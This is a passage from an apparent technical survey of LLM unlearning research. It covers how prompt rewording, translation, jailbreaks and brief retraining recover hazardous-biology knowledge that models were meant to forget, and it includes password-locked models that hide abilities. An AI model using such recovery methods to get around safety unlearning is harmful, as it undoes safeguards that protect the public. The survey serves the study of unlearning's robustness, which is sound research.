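Suppression comes from a steady push in one direction, so halving the step size doubles the number of steps it takes. Luo and colleagues attribute the loss of understanding to accumulated noise in the updates. After t random steps of size η, the weights have moved only about η√t, so moving a fixed distance takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η². At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression therefore takes ten times as many steps and loss of understanding a hundred times as many. The team saw a similar gap in a transformer pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one. Models specialized at a low learning rate should therefore be the best at using old material when a prompt contains it.

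### Prompts after unlearning

Models trained with early unlearning methods could still reveal the targeted knowledge when people asked for it differently. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a Llama 2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. GPT-4 had rated the model's familiarity with the books 77 per cent lower than the original's. When Lynch and colleagues asked trivia questions instead, the model beat the original on short-answer questions and nearly matched it on questions with two options. Its training had targeted writing Harry Potter prose rather than answering trivia. Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian recovered little of the knowledge, though the original model also did poorly in those languages.

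Later studies mostly use WMDP. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and LLMU, which raises prediction error on forget-set text while holding other behaviour steady. They added five worked examples from other subjects, reworded the questions in several ways or translated them, and reported the best result for each model. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, ran a similar range of prompts against eight methods. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, tested five methods by giving the unlearned models worked examples from several sources. The 2025 and 2026 studies both included ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which trains a model to avoid words that signal expertise in the subject. The table gives the percentage of WMDP's biology questions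 answered correctly, where guessing scores 25. Zephyr is an open chat model with seven billion weights.

| Study | Model and method | Change to the prompt | Before | After | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Stickland | Zephyr, RMU | Translation | 14.6 | 29.3 | 66.3 |
| Doshi and Stickland | Llama 3, RMU | Five maths examples | 10.8 | 21.3 | 71.0 |
| Doshi and Stickland | Llama 3, LLMU | Translation | 3.0 | 37.4 | 71.0 |
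| Jang and colleagues | Zephyr, ELM | Best rewording | about 30 | 57.3 | 66.5 |
| Diamant and colleagues | Zephyr, ELM | General biology examples | 26.6 | 55.8 | 65.9 |
| Diamant and colleagues | Llama 3, ELM | General biology examples | 33.2 | 39.1 | 69.1 |
| Diamant and colleagues | Zephyr, RMU | General biology examples | 31.7 | 28.6 | 65.9 |

Doshi and Stickland's gains came from getting the models to answer at all. They count a missing answer as wrong, so a score can fall below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They also report accuracy on answered questions alone, so the share answered can be calculated. For the LLMU version of Llama, translation raised that share from about 5 to 77 per cent, while accuracy on answered questions fell from 59 to 49 per cent. Their most striking gain, 1,750 per cent on cybersecurity questions, was a rise in score from 1.0 to 17.8, still worse than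 guessing.

Even a score well above 25 per cent may not need much biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option gets 46 per cent of these questions right. Only the two results for ELM on Zephyr are higher than that. Jang and colleagues' reworded prompt contained no biology, but after ELM it also let linear probes read the answers from the model's internal states. The probes had found little there with the plain question, so ELM had hidden the knowledge under ordinary prompts without destroying it. After RMU, the probes found nothing with either prompt.

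Diamant and colleagues got the best recovery from prompt examples that were least like the hazardous material. Zephyr with ELM scored 39.7 per cent after examples from WMDP itself, 47.1 after safe questions on neighbouring topics, and 55.8 after high-school and college biology questions. Perhaps the suppression is strongest when the prompt resembles hazardous text. On the safe neighbouring questions, the model's score rose from 28 to 93 per cent with examples of the same kind, so ELM had also suppressed a good deal of harmless biology.

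Other tests show more recovery. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasizing the key words in a question restored, on average, between 30.7 and 54.4 per cent of supposedly forgotten knowledge across six unlearning methods. Asking in a different language can also help, since unlearning in one language may not reach another. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), about half of the effect of unlearning in English carried over to languages with similar words, but much less carried over to Russian or Portuguese. The language of the reply matters too. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that questions in a language the model writes poorly could still reach internal states that support accurate answers in another language.

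### Jailbreaks as evidence

A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, can also test whether an unlearned model still has the knowledge it was meant to lose. Diamant and colleagues tried three attacks on each model and recorded the highest score. Versions of Llama 3 unlearned with RMU, SimNPO and OrthoGrad had scored about the same on plain questions about hazardous biology. Under attack, the RMU version's score rose only from 25.0 to 28.1 per cent, while the SimNPO version's rose from 26.1 to 60.1 and the OrthoGrad version's from 27.4 to 62.5, close to the original model's 69.1.

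The most successful attack usually needed access to the model's weights to search for a prompt, but did not change them. Against OrthoGrad, the two attacks that used only conversation scored 24.7 per cent, no better than guessing. This form of recovery is therefore easy for someone who has the weights but may be impossible for a customer who can only converse with the model. With ELM on Zephyr, however, an attack without the weights scored 54.1 per cent, against 49.3 for the one that used them.

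Diamant and colleagues dropped a fourth attack, in which a second language model writes the prompts, because some of the prompts contained the answer. The team could detect when the tested model had merely repeated an answer, but not when it had used subtler hints, so they could not tell whether the score measured the tested model's knowledge or the second model's.

### Supplying what the weights lack

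Some recoveries fall between drawing out knowledge the model still has and supplying it in the prompt. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* gives the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano. The model can still infer this if it knows that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that a user can put back even knowledge that a developer has removed perfectly. In their illustration, a model builds concepts from basic features. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Suppose a developer removes "tiger" so thoroughly that the model might as well never have met one. The developer can't also remove "big" and "striped", because the model needs them for zebras. A user can then describe a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason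 about tigers again. In their notation, roughly:

M(X) ≈ M̂(prompt + X)

"UnUnlearning" describes how a model that has unlearned forbidden material can use it again when the prompt reintroduces it. The paper calls this ununlearning and concludes that developers also need to filter what goes into and comes out of a model.

The argument doesn't show how much a user gains. Anyone who can describe a tiger accurately already knows what one is, so the model helps only with what it can work out beyond the description. It may be able to work out a lot in chemistry but very little in a quiz about invented people.

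Shumailov and colleagues also claim that imperfect unlearning can only make the problem worse, but experiments suggest otherwise. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) made two models unlearn facts about fictitious authors, then asked about those facts with the answer in the prompt. All six unlearning methods damaged the models' ability to use it. On Gemma 2B, a small Google model, RMU and two other methods cut performance to nearly zero, and the model treated with RMU answered one question with a string of meaningless syllables. The other three methods cut performance by at least 15.5 per cent. A model that had never seen the facts could presumably have copied the answer from the prompt.

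Peng and colleagues regard this as a defect, because a user may have a good reason to paste in a personal record that the developer had to erase from the model. They added a term to the training objective that rewards the unlearned model for answering as the original did when the facts are in the prompt. Across three methods, the average score with the facts supplied rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen3-8B, out of a maximum of 1. Recall without the facts changed by only 2 or 3 percentage points. Developers can therefore largely choose whether an unlearned model can still use erased facts when they appear in the prompt.

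O'Brien and colleagues ran the most direct comparison with models that never learned the material. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights, some on all their data and others on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. They were concerned that an AI agent with a search tool could look up dangerous facts it didn't know. To test this, they took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from WMDP's forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from them. Each question had to have one correct answer that experts would already know, and be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The models answered the 1,000 questions both "closed-book", without the abstract, and "open-book", with it in the prompt.

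Given the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered baseline. Some models, both filtered and unfiltered, had also gone through circuit breaking, which trains adapters to make a model's internal states on harmful text orthogonal to their original directions. These models did poorly even when given the answer. Circuit breaking had impaired their ability to read about biology, which filtering had left intact. None of the defences worked when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the subject and then supplied the abstract.

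The questions were designed to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, so the test measures whether a model can find an answer in a paragraph. It doesn't show that a filtered model with a stack of papers could plan an experiment. Open-book success doesn't count as savings either, because models that never learned the material also did well. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can give a model a search tool can usually search without the model, which limits the extra help it provides. They also suggest that a provider could use this result by keeping such knowledge in a database that only trusted users can access.

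### When no prompt works

If a prompt gets a narrowed model to do a task without supplying the answer, the ability was in the weights. Failing to find such a prompt doesn't show that the ability is gone, because, as Greenblatt and colleagues note, an untried one might work.

Worked examples in a prompt can also keep a model from using what it knows. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) describes models that recall the right formula when they recognize the scientific terms in a question, but may instead try to fit a pattern to the numbers when given worked examples. Naming the formula in the prompt did not reliably prevent this. Something similar may have happened in Diamant and colleagues' tests of Zephyr after unlearning with SimNPO, where the model scored 45.6 per cent on plain hazardous-biology questions and about 27 per cent with worked examples. An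 evaluator who tested only with examples would have greatly overestimated how well the unlearning had worked.

Brief retraining can restore abilities that even a thorough search for prompts fails to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their password-locked models to give weak answers to multiple-choice questions even when the prompt included a correctly answered example, yet fine-tuning on a few hundred questions recovered most of the hidden performance. With Doshi and Stickland's best prompt, Zephyr scored 29.3 per cent on hazardous biology after unlearning with RMU. The same model scored 65.7 per cent after they trained it on general web text for 1,000 steps, which took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. It had scored 66.3 per cent before unlearning.

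## Brief retraining of models made to unlearn

Doshi and Stickland retrained Zephyr on general web text, from which it could hardly have learned all the hazardous biology it regained, so most of that knowledge had probably survived RMU. Several teams have since used brief retraining to find out how much knowledge an unlearned model retains and what kind and amount of text brings it back.

### What unlearning methods change

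Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards, so each step makes the texts in the forget set less probable. Gradient difference combines this with ordinary training on the retain set, and the optimizer tries to make the following total as small as possible:

loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

The number α sets the weight of the retain loss, and α = 0 gives plain gradient ascent. If α is 1 and both losses start at 2, the total is 0. If the forget loss then climbs to 6 while the retain loss stays at 2, the total falls to −4. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) note in *Unlearning That Lasts* that the forget term has no lower limit, so long training can wreck the rest of the model. When they tested a Llama model with three billion weights, gradient ascent cut accuracy on retain questions from 60.1 per cent to zero, and gradient difference cut it to 46.8 per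 cent.

The formula doesn't depend on where a fact is stored, so an update that only makes the model less likely to write the fact lowers the total just as well as one that erases it.

RMU changes the model's internal states instead. The developer chooses a layer partway through the network and a random direction that stays fixed during training. Training then pushes that layer's state on forget-set text towards a long vector in the random direction, while keeping its state on retain-set text close to the original model's. When the forbidden subject comes up, the later layers receive something close to noise.

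In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a close variant that adds the chosen vector to the original state. With a random vector, Zephyr's score on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 54.4 to 25.6 per cent. With a vector associated with truthful answers, it fell to 28.2 per cent, and the model also did better on a separate test of truthfulness. Because two such different vectors worked about equally well, the method probably drowns out the old signal and may leave the weights that produced it largely intact.

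### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

To keep the retraining from teaching the test answers, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used facts that give practically no clue to one another. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If a method has fully removed the answer, the weights should look the same as they would have if the other year had been correct. In symbols,

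I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ the trained weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and I the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so they estimated it with an experiment.

1. They assembled sets of 785 facts. One set covered the years of major events in the twentieth century. Another came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and a third from WMDP, after they had filtered out questions that shared information or tested skills.
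2. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all 785 facts, written out as plain text. The methods were gradient difference, RMU and ordinary training on wrong answers. For the main results they used only models whose accuracy on retain questions had dropped by 5 per cent or less.
3. They retrained the unlearned model on 628 of the facts, now in the form of multiple-choice questions. Each run made six passes through them, and they tried six learning rates.
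4. They tested the model on the 157 facts they had held out, and kept the best score. They did this for two choices of held-out facts and averaged the results.
5. They put the original model through the same retraining and compared the two.

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-out facts after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model on them after the same retraining

Suppose the original model gets 126 of the 157 held-out questions right after retraining, and the unlearned model gets 47 right before retraining and 113 after it. The recovery rate is 113/126, or 0.90, and doesn't depend on the 47. With four options per question, a model that had lost everything would still get about 39 right by guessing, for a recovery rate of 0.31. Subtracting 39 from both 113 and 126 gives 74/87, or 0.85, which is a fairer figure for the share of knowledge recovered.

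For facts that Llama had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 0.88 with every method. The 628 retraining questions contained practically no information about the other 157, so a model without those facts should have kept guessing. The facts must still have been in the weights, hidden by unlearning. Deeb and Roger had unlearned all of them together, so retraining on some could reverse a general suppression of answers and expose the rest.

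The argument depends on the facts being independent. Deeb and Roger could check this directly only with a fourth set of facts, random birth years for people they had invented. A model not previously trained on these facts scored at most 31.2 per cent after the same retraining, not far above guessing. Retraining might also teach tricks for multiple-choice tests, such as picking the longest option, but the original model had the same chance to learn them, and they presumably don't help when the options are all years.

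They also ran the test on a model in which they knew the facts were hidden. They taught Llama the invented birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, until it answered 98 per cent correctly. Then they froze the first half, where the birthdays had been learned, and ran gradient difference on the second. Accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten fell to 35 per cent, against 82 per cent on the invented birthdays the model was supposed to keep. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83 per cent.

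The facts survived even when Deeb and Roger unlearned more aggressively. On the questions about years, they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 per cent, and held-out accuracy after retraining was still high.

The test can miss hidden knowledge if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network, because retraining on some facts would then not recover the others. The test also works only for separate facts. The ability to write code, like most of the general abilities that a narrowed product might hide, does not divide easily into one half for retraining and an independent half for testing.

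When Llama had learned the invented birthdays by fine-tuning, however, gradient difference and training on wrong answers brought the recovery rate below 0.35, about what guessing would give. RMU still left it high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which would make them easier to remove. Several popular benchmarks test unlearning on invented facts that the model was first trained on, so they may make unlearning look more durable than it is for pretrained knowledge.

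### Four kinds of forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared what happened to the forget set with what happened to everything else, before and after brief retraining. They call forgetting catastrophic when the model also loses what it should have kept, and reversible when retraining nearly restores accuracy on the forget set. That gives four regimes:

- In reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting, accuracy drops mainly on the forget set, and retraining restores it.
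- In reversible, catastrophic forgetting, accuracy collapses on both the forget set and the retain set, and retraining restores it.
- In irreversible, catastrophic forgetting, accuracy collapses on both and stays down.
- In irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting, the model loses the forget set for good and keeps the rest, which is the purpose of unlearning.

Xu and colleagues worked mainly with Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights, and their forget sets were program code and abstracts of scientific papers. A single request to forget usually caused a modest loss that retraining reversed. After 100 requests in a row, gradient ascent had lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9 per cent to zero. The researchers then tried to restore it. Rounding the weights to 4 bits left accuracy at 0.00 per cent, although this kind of rounding, called quantization, has undone unlearning in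 other models. Five worked examples from the forget set raised accuracy to 0.01 per cent, and rewording the inputs or adding a jailbreak raised it to 0.03 per cent. Brief retraining raised it to 78.2 per cent.

The recovery is weaker evidence about the forgotten texts than it appears, because the model had lost far more than those texts. In a run with a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5 to 6.2 per cent, and the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 39.6 to zero. Retraining on the forget set brought the maths score back to 39.9. The abstracts and code in that set are unlikely to have taught the model to solve word problems, so a general ability that had vanished returned after a little training on something else.

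Recovery depended on the learning rate used during unlearning. At six times the rate, again over 100 requests, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 per cent to zero and recovered only to 2.1, while the maths score stayed at zero. With six requests at that high rate, gradient ascent cut the maths score to 5.8, and retraining raised it only to 18.4, even though accuracy on the forget set recovered most of the way. Brief retraining can also damage an ability. Gradient difference left the maths score almost unchanged at 37.8, but it fell to 7.3 after retraining.

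Results for RMU were similar. At the middle of three learning rates, retraining raised accuracy on the forget set from 22.1 to 78.5 per cent. At the highest rate, it raised forget-set accuracy from 2.3 to 45.5 per cent and retain-set accuracy from 5.1 to 56.8 per cent. This is some evidence of lasting damage to the forgotten material in particular, though retain-set accuracy did not fully recover either.

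Xu and colleagues also looked for a sign of reversibility that doesn't require retraining. They measured how far a model's internal states had moved from the original's, averaged over its layers. For gradient ascent on Yi-6B, the distance was about 133 in the run that never recovered, and about 12 and 10 in two runs that did. But these distances aren't comparable between models. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights recovered from a distance of about 40, while a Llama 3 model at about 34 barely recovered.

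### Which texts are enough

Xu and colleagues provide the best evidence on how the amount of retraining text affects recovery. They took the same Yi-6B model, whose accuracy on the forget set had fallen to zero after 100 unlearning requests, and retrained copies of it on different amounts of three kinds of text. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained copies on the forget set. The original model scored 78.9 per cent.

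| Amount of text, relative to the forget set | Text from the forget set | Text from the retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30 per cent | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60 per cent | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100 per cent | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

The first column is the least informative about what the model remembered, because the larger samples contain much of what the test covers. The other two columns are more informative because their texts are not in the test. Retraining on unrelated text had no effect in small amounts but a large effect in larger amounts.

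Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, asked whether someone without the forget set could reverse unlearning by retraining a model on public material. They took 15 WMDP questions and had a GPT model write general paragraphs from public articles on the same subjects, making sure that the paragraphs answered none of the test questions. After retraining on these paragraphs, models answered 70 questions without multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. In one comparison, Zephyr's score fell from 5.92 to 1.09 after unlearning with gradient difference, then rose to 5.2 after retraining. The scores reflect how relevant and useful an answer looked, so some of the gain may come from the model writing fluently again.

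A test with invented authors makes that explanation less likely. Hu and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious writers, and made a small Microsoft model unlearn ten of them. They then retrained it on material about those writers that left out one chosen book by each. When asked for another famous book by one of the writers, the unlearned model had answered "Tensor Law". After retraining, it gave the correct title, "Le Petit Sultan", which it could not have learned from the retraining data. This worked more than 70 per cent of the time after light unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning. The success rate fell when retraining went beyond 40 steps.

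Hu and colleagues think retraining works through associations that unlearning leaves in place, and built a small experiment to show this. They made a Llama 2 model memorize lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, then unlearned the lists until the model stopped producing the pair. Retraining used only the parts of the lists up to "Anthony", so the retraining text never showed "Mark" after it. When the pair had occurred seven times in the original data, the model wrote "Mark" after "Anthony" in 8 per cent of cases after 7 steps of retraining, 48 per cent after 12 and 100 per cent after 17. When the pair had occurred only once, the model never produced it.

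*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that it matters more whether the retraining text has the same form as the forgotten text than whether it covers the same subject. The researchers used the TOFU dataset to make a model forget the full names of certain authors, then compared two sets of retraining questions. One set asked for other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, retraining on the first set did not recover the forgotten names, however long it continued, while the second set brought them back within a few updates.

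To explain this, they separated each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is ...") and the name itself. During unlearning, the loss rose more on the template than on the name. The model had largely stopped producing that kind of sentence, and retraining on questions of the same form taught it to do so again, after which it could still fill in the old name. This resembles the shared shift that Palit and colleagues found in fine-tuned models, where one broad change hides many separate facts.

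As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each question in the forget set in several forms, so that unlearning could no longer succeed by suppressing one template. After 50 steps of unlearning on the varied questions, retraining brought back none of the names. The model also kept more of what it was meant to keep, but its average score on the retain set was still only 0.31 out of 1, compared with 0.16 after unlearning on the original questions.

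### Why studies disagree about unrelated text

Yoon and colleagues found that, on a Harry Potter benchmark, retraining on filler text like "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much knowledge as retraining on text about the books. Hu and colleagues recovered very little by retraining on gibberish. The table shows their result beside two others, each with its own measure of the percentage recovered. Singh and colleagues tested open-ended questions about little-known episodes in history, and the original model answered 76 per cent of them.

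| Study | What the model had unlearned | Before retraining | After unrelated text | After closer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | The pair "Anthony Mark" | 0 | 9 | 100 |
| Xu and colleagues | Abstracts and code, by gradient ascent | 0 | 65.7 | 79.2 |
| Singh and colleagues | Historical facts, by gradient difference | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| Singh and colleagues | The same facts, by RMU | 12 | 14 | 24 |

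The amount of retraining explains part of the difference. Xu and colleagues would also have concluded that unrelated text is useless if they had stopped at an amount of text a tenth the size of the forget set. An earlier benchmark had ranked on-topic text clearly above filler, but it trained for one pass over each set, and the sets differed in size. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every set for the same number of steps and took the best score along the way, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared.

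The ability the model had lost probably matters even more. Yi-6B had stopped working as a language model, and almost any real text helps retrain it as one. The model with the lists of names had to produce particular words in order, and gibberish doesn't train that. "Unrelated" text can also be anything from gibberish to ordinary prose on another subject. Deeb and Roger's retraining facts were unrelated to their test facts, but unlearning had affected both, so the retraining facts were much closer to the target than random text would be.

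Similarity of form doesn't explain every case. Yoon and colleagues measure it by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one string into another. The filler and general text about wizards both scored 0.18 for similarity to the Harry Potter questions, so the measure does little to explain why either worked.

### When little comes back

Singh and colleagues have the strongest case that unlearning can last. Their method, JensUn, trains a model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea" and to leave its answers to retain questions as they were. Other methods use a refusal as the target too, but JensUn measures the gap between the model's output and the target with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This has an upper limit, and it also starts gently. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the desired refusal token. The size of the push on the model's outputs is then

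- 2(1 − q) with the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence, and
- q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) with the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

At the start, q is tiny. If it is 0.001, the first expression is about 2 and the second about 0.007. A strong early push damages general ability, permanently in their experiments, whereas a gentler one lets unlearning run for longer.

The test set had 20 questions on each of five topics, including the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. Singh and colleagues counted a fact as remembered if the model got it right under any of 15 rewordings, with or without worked examples in the prompt. JensUn reduced the score from 76 per cent to zero, while accuracy on retain questions fell from 60.1 to 56.0 per cent. They then retrained the model on the forget-set questions for two topics and tested it on the other three. It correctly answered 3 of the 60 held-out questions (5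 per cent) after 200 steps and 9 (15 per cent) after 1,000.

If the original model was as accurate on the three topics as on the whole set, it would have answered about 46 of the 60 correctly, so retraining restored about a fifth of what was lost. Deeb and Roger found recovery rates of at least 0.88 in a similar design. The scoring also favours recovery, since a correct answer to any one of many wordings is enough. Varied wording during unlearning can't fully explain the resistance, because Singh and colleagues used five paraphrases of each question with all their methods, and the model unlearned by gradient difference still went from 2 to 51 per cent.

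However, the facts that Singh and colleagues used may be easier to remove than a large body of technical knowledge, because they deliberately chose facts with few connections to the rest of the training data. Longer unlearning also made the facts harder to recover. After 200 steps of JensUn, retraining on the retain set brought back 23 per cent of the facts, and after 400 steps only 3 per cent. Resistance also depends on how the model is retrained. Deeb and Roger tested a model protected by RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text to make fine-tuning harder. After a wide search over learning rates and numbers of passes, they matched the scores they got from fine-tuning the original model.

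Xu and colleagues saw what looked like irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting when they restricted gradient difference to the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 27.8 per cent, and retraining on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5. But accuracy on the retain set also fell, from 65.5 to 51.4, so the method damaged knowledge it was meant to keep. These runs also retrained only on retain-set or unrelated data, whereas in the main experiments a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance.

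Low recovery can also mean that the model is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) applied the same relearning attack to Llama 3.1 8B after each of 11 unlearning methods. Five methods had reduced the model's score on hazardous questions without badly damaging the model, and the attack restored between 6 and 30 points of that score, including 27 for RMU. It restored between 0 and about 1 point after gradient ascent, gradient difference and a third method, but these had also ruined the model's general accuracy. The remaining three methods showed no recovery because they had hardly changed the model.

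Ataee and Triantafillou's proposed procedure, TRIAGE, separates these cases by estimating how much the model's sensitivity to changes in its weights has shifted on three kinds of text: the forget set, neighbouring material that the model should keep, and general prose. The shift on general prose was 11 to 15 per cent in the three wrecked models and about 2 per cent or less in the five that recovered. A wrecked model can sometimes be repaired, as the return of maths in Yi-6B shows. Ataee and Triantafillou gave each model a modest, fixed amount of training, and more might have revived some of the wrecked ones.

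### Recovered scores without recovered knowledge

A rising multiple-choice score can overstate recovery. In a study posted on an online forum, one researcher tested six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, which scored 73.2 per cent on WMDP's biology questions before unlearning. Removing a single direction from the internal states of the RMU version raised its score from 28.0 to 53.9 per cent, and doing the same to a variant of RMU raised its score from 34.3 to 57.9 per cent. The researcher then had the models write out their answers to questions on which their choices had changed. Only 40 per cent of the RMU version's explanations and 47 per cent of the variant's supported the chosen answer. The others contradicted it, were incoherent or gave it no support.

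Those figures come from removing a direction, though a smaller check after fine-tuning showed a similar pattern. Even on questions the two models had answered correctly all along, only 60 to 63 per cent of the explanations were sound, so much of the poor reasoning was a general fault of the unlearned models. The gap between the two sets of figures is therefore a better guide to false recovery than the 40 per cent alone.

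In the same study, fine-tuning on grade-school maths, which is unrelated to biology, had varied effects. It raised the RMU version's biology score from 28.1 to 69.5 per cent while its MMLU score fell by about three points, so the gain was specific to what it had unlearned. The gradient difference version's biology score rose from 26.4 to 54.1, but its MMLU score also more than doubled, from 24.9 to 54.7, so that model was recovering its general abilities, including biology. A third version, made with a method called negative preference optimization, gained 22 points on biology even though it wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt.

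The form of the test matters most for RMU. Hu and colleagues could easily restore multiple-choice answers after RMU but could not get the model to complete sentences about the same material. Singh and colleagues found that retraining an RMU model on unrelated data barely changed its score on open-ended questions. Deeb and Roger measured recovery with multiple-choice questions, so their RMU results show that the model can still recognize the right answer, but not necessarily that it can write it. The evidence of recovery is clearer for gradient difference, because the model that Singh and colleagues retrained on unrelated data went back to answering half of their open-ended history questions.

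## Pruned and quantized models

Pruning often costs a model some of its abilities, while quantization can bring back material that a model had been made to unlearn.

### What pruning takes out

The simplest kind of pruning sets individual weights to zero. Wanda, a widely used method, scores each weight by its size and the activity of its inputs, then zeroes the lowest scorers. The weight matrix keeps its shape, so ordinary software still stores every zero and multiplies by it. *PASER* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that these scattered zeros limit the speedup.

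Removing a whole neuron shrinks the model. A neuron's weights fill a row in each matrix that feeds it and a column in the matrix it feeds, so an engineer can delete those rows and that column, leaving smaller matrices. Dropping a layer removes all of its matrices.

A mixture-of-experts model makes large cuts easier still. Part of each layer consists of many parallel experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has 32 experts in each of its 24 layers and uses four per layer for each token. The experts hold over 90 per cent of the weights, and an engineer can delete one along with its entry in the router.

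All of these cuts destroy the values of the removed weights. Later training can give a zeroed weight a new value, but a sliced model has fewer weights to train. In both cases, any ability the model regains must come from the surviving weights or from new training.

### Answers demoted, not erased

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, used Wanda to set half the weights of Qwen3-8B to zero without retraining it. They asked the original and the pruned model 200 questions in each of nine languages. Accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili, so there were many questions that only the original model got right.

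They asked each question in two forms. In the open form, the model wrote an answer, always choosing its most probable next token. In the multiple-choice form, they compared the probabilities the model gave to four options. Of the questions the original model had answered correctly in both forms, the pruned model failed only the open form on 12 per cent in English, 39 per cent in Swahili and 50 per cent in Bengali.

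On these questions, the right answer had usually slipped a few places. Its first token had a median rank of 3.5 after pruning, out of a vocabulary of 151,936, compared with 17 on questions that the original model had already got wrong. For example, when asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century", with the correct first token ranked third. The new answer is vaguer but not false. The scoring only checks whether the reply contains the reference answer, so some of the measured damage is probably harmless rewording.

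A model that picks its words with some randomness can still output the token it ranks third. Wen and colleagues had each model write ten answers to a question and counted a success if any was right.

| Qwen3-8B | Original | Half the weights zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer only | 46.9 | 37.8 |
| Any of ten sampled answers | 57.0 | 56.3 |

Pruning had lowered the model's accuracy by nine points on its first choice, but by less than one point when it had ten tries. The ten-try score is an upper limit on what a user would get, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of the ten is right. Recovery also varied by language, with ten samples including a correct answer to 59 per cent of the questions that the pruned model had got wrong in Swahili, but only 12 per cent in Bengali and Telugu.

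Including one worked example in the prompt also closed much of the gap. With shortened passages, the example cut the original model's lead over the pruned one from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic, but only from 10.0 to 7.5 in Bengali. The example may have helped partly by showing what form of answer was wanted.

Every prompt included a passage to answer from, so the results show that the ability to find an answer in a Swahili text and put it into words survived pruning. Wen and colleagues often describe the results as being about knowledge, but these results don't show whether facts that a model has to recall from its own weights survive pruning equally well.

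Smaller models fared worse. Wen and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. The two largest lost at most 2 per cent of their multiple-choice accuracy, while the smaller ones lost at least as much accuracy on multiple-choice questions as on open answers. Smaller models may store fewer duplicate copies of information, so pruning removes the only copy. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, behaved like the larger Qwen models. Wen and colleagues didn't retrain the small models, so the loss may not be permanent.

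### Cutting out neurons

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, cut neurons out of models that already specialized in maths or programming. They chose which neurons to cut with a score that compares each neuron's activity on the specialty with its activity on two off-task sets, questions about a passage and everyday conversation:

selectivity = (average activity on the specialty − average activity off-task) ÷ standard deviation

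They removed the lowest-scoring neurons, then trained an adapter with two passes over 7,000 to 7,500 examples of the specialty. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Original | 20% of neurons cut | After retraining | 35% cut | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7 billion weights | 94.5 | 85.7 | 88.3 | 57.9 | 73.8 |
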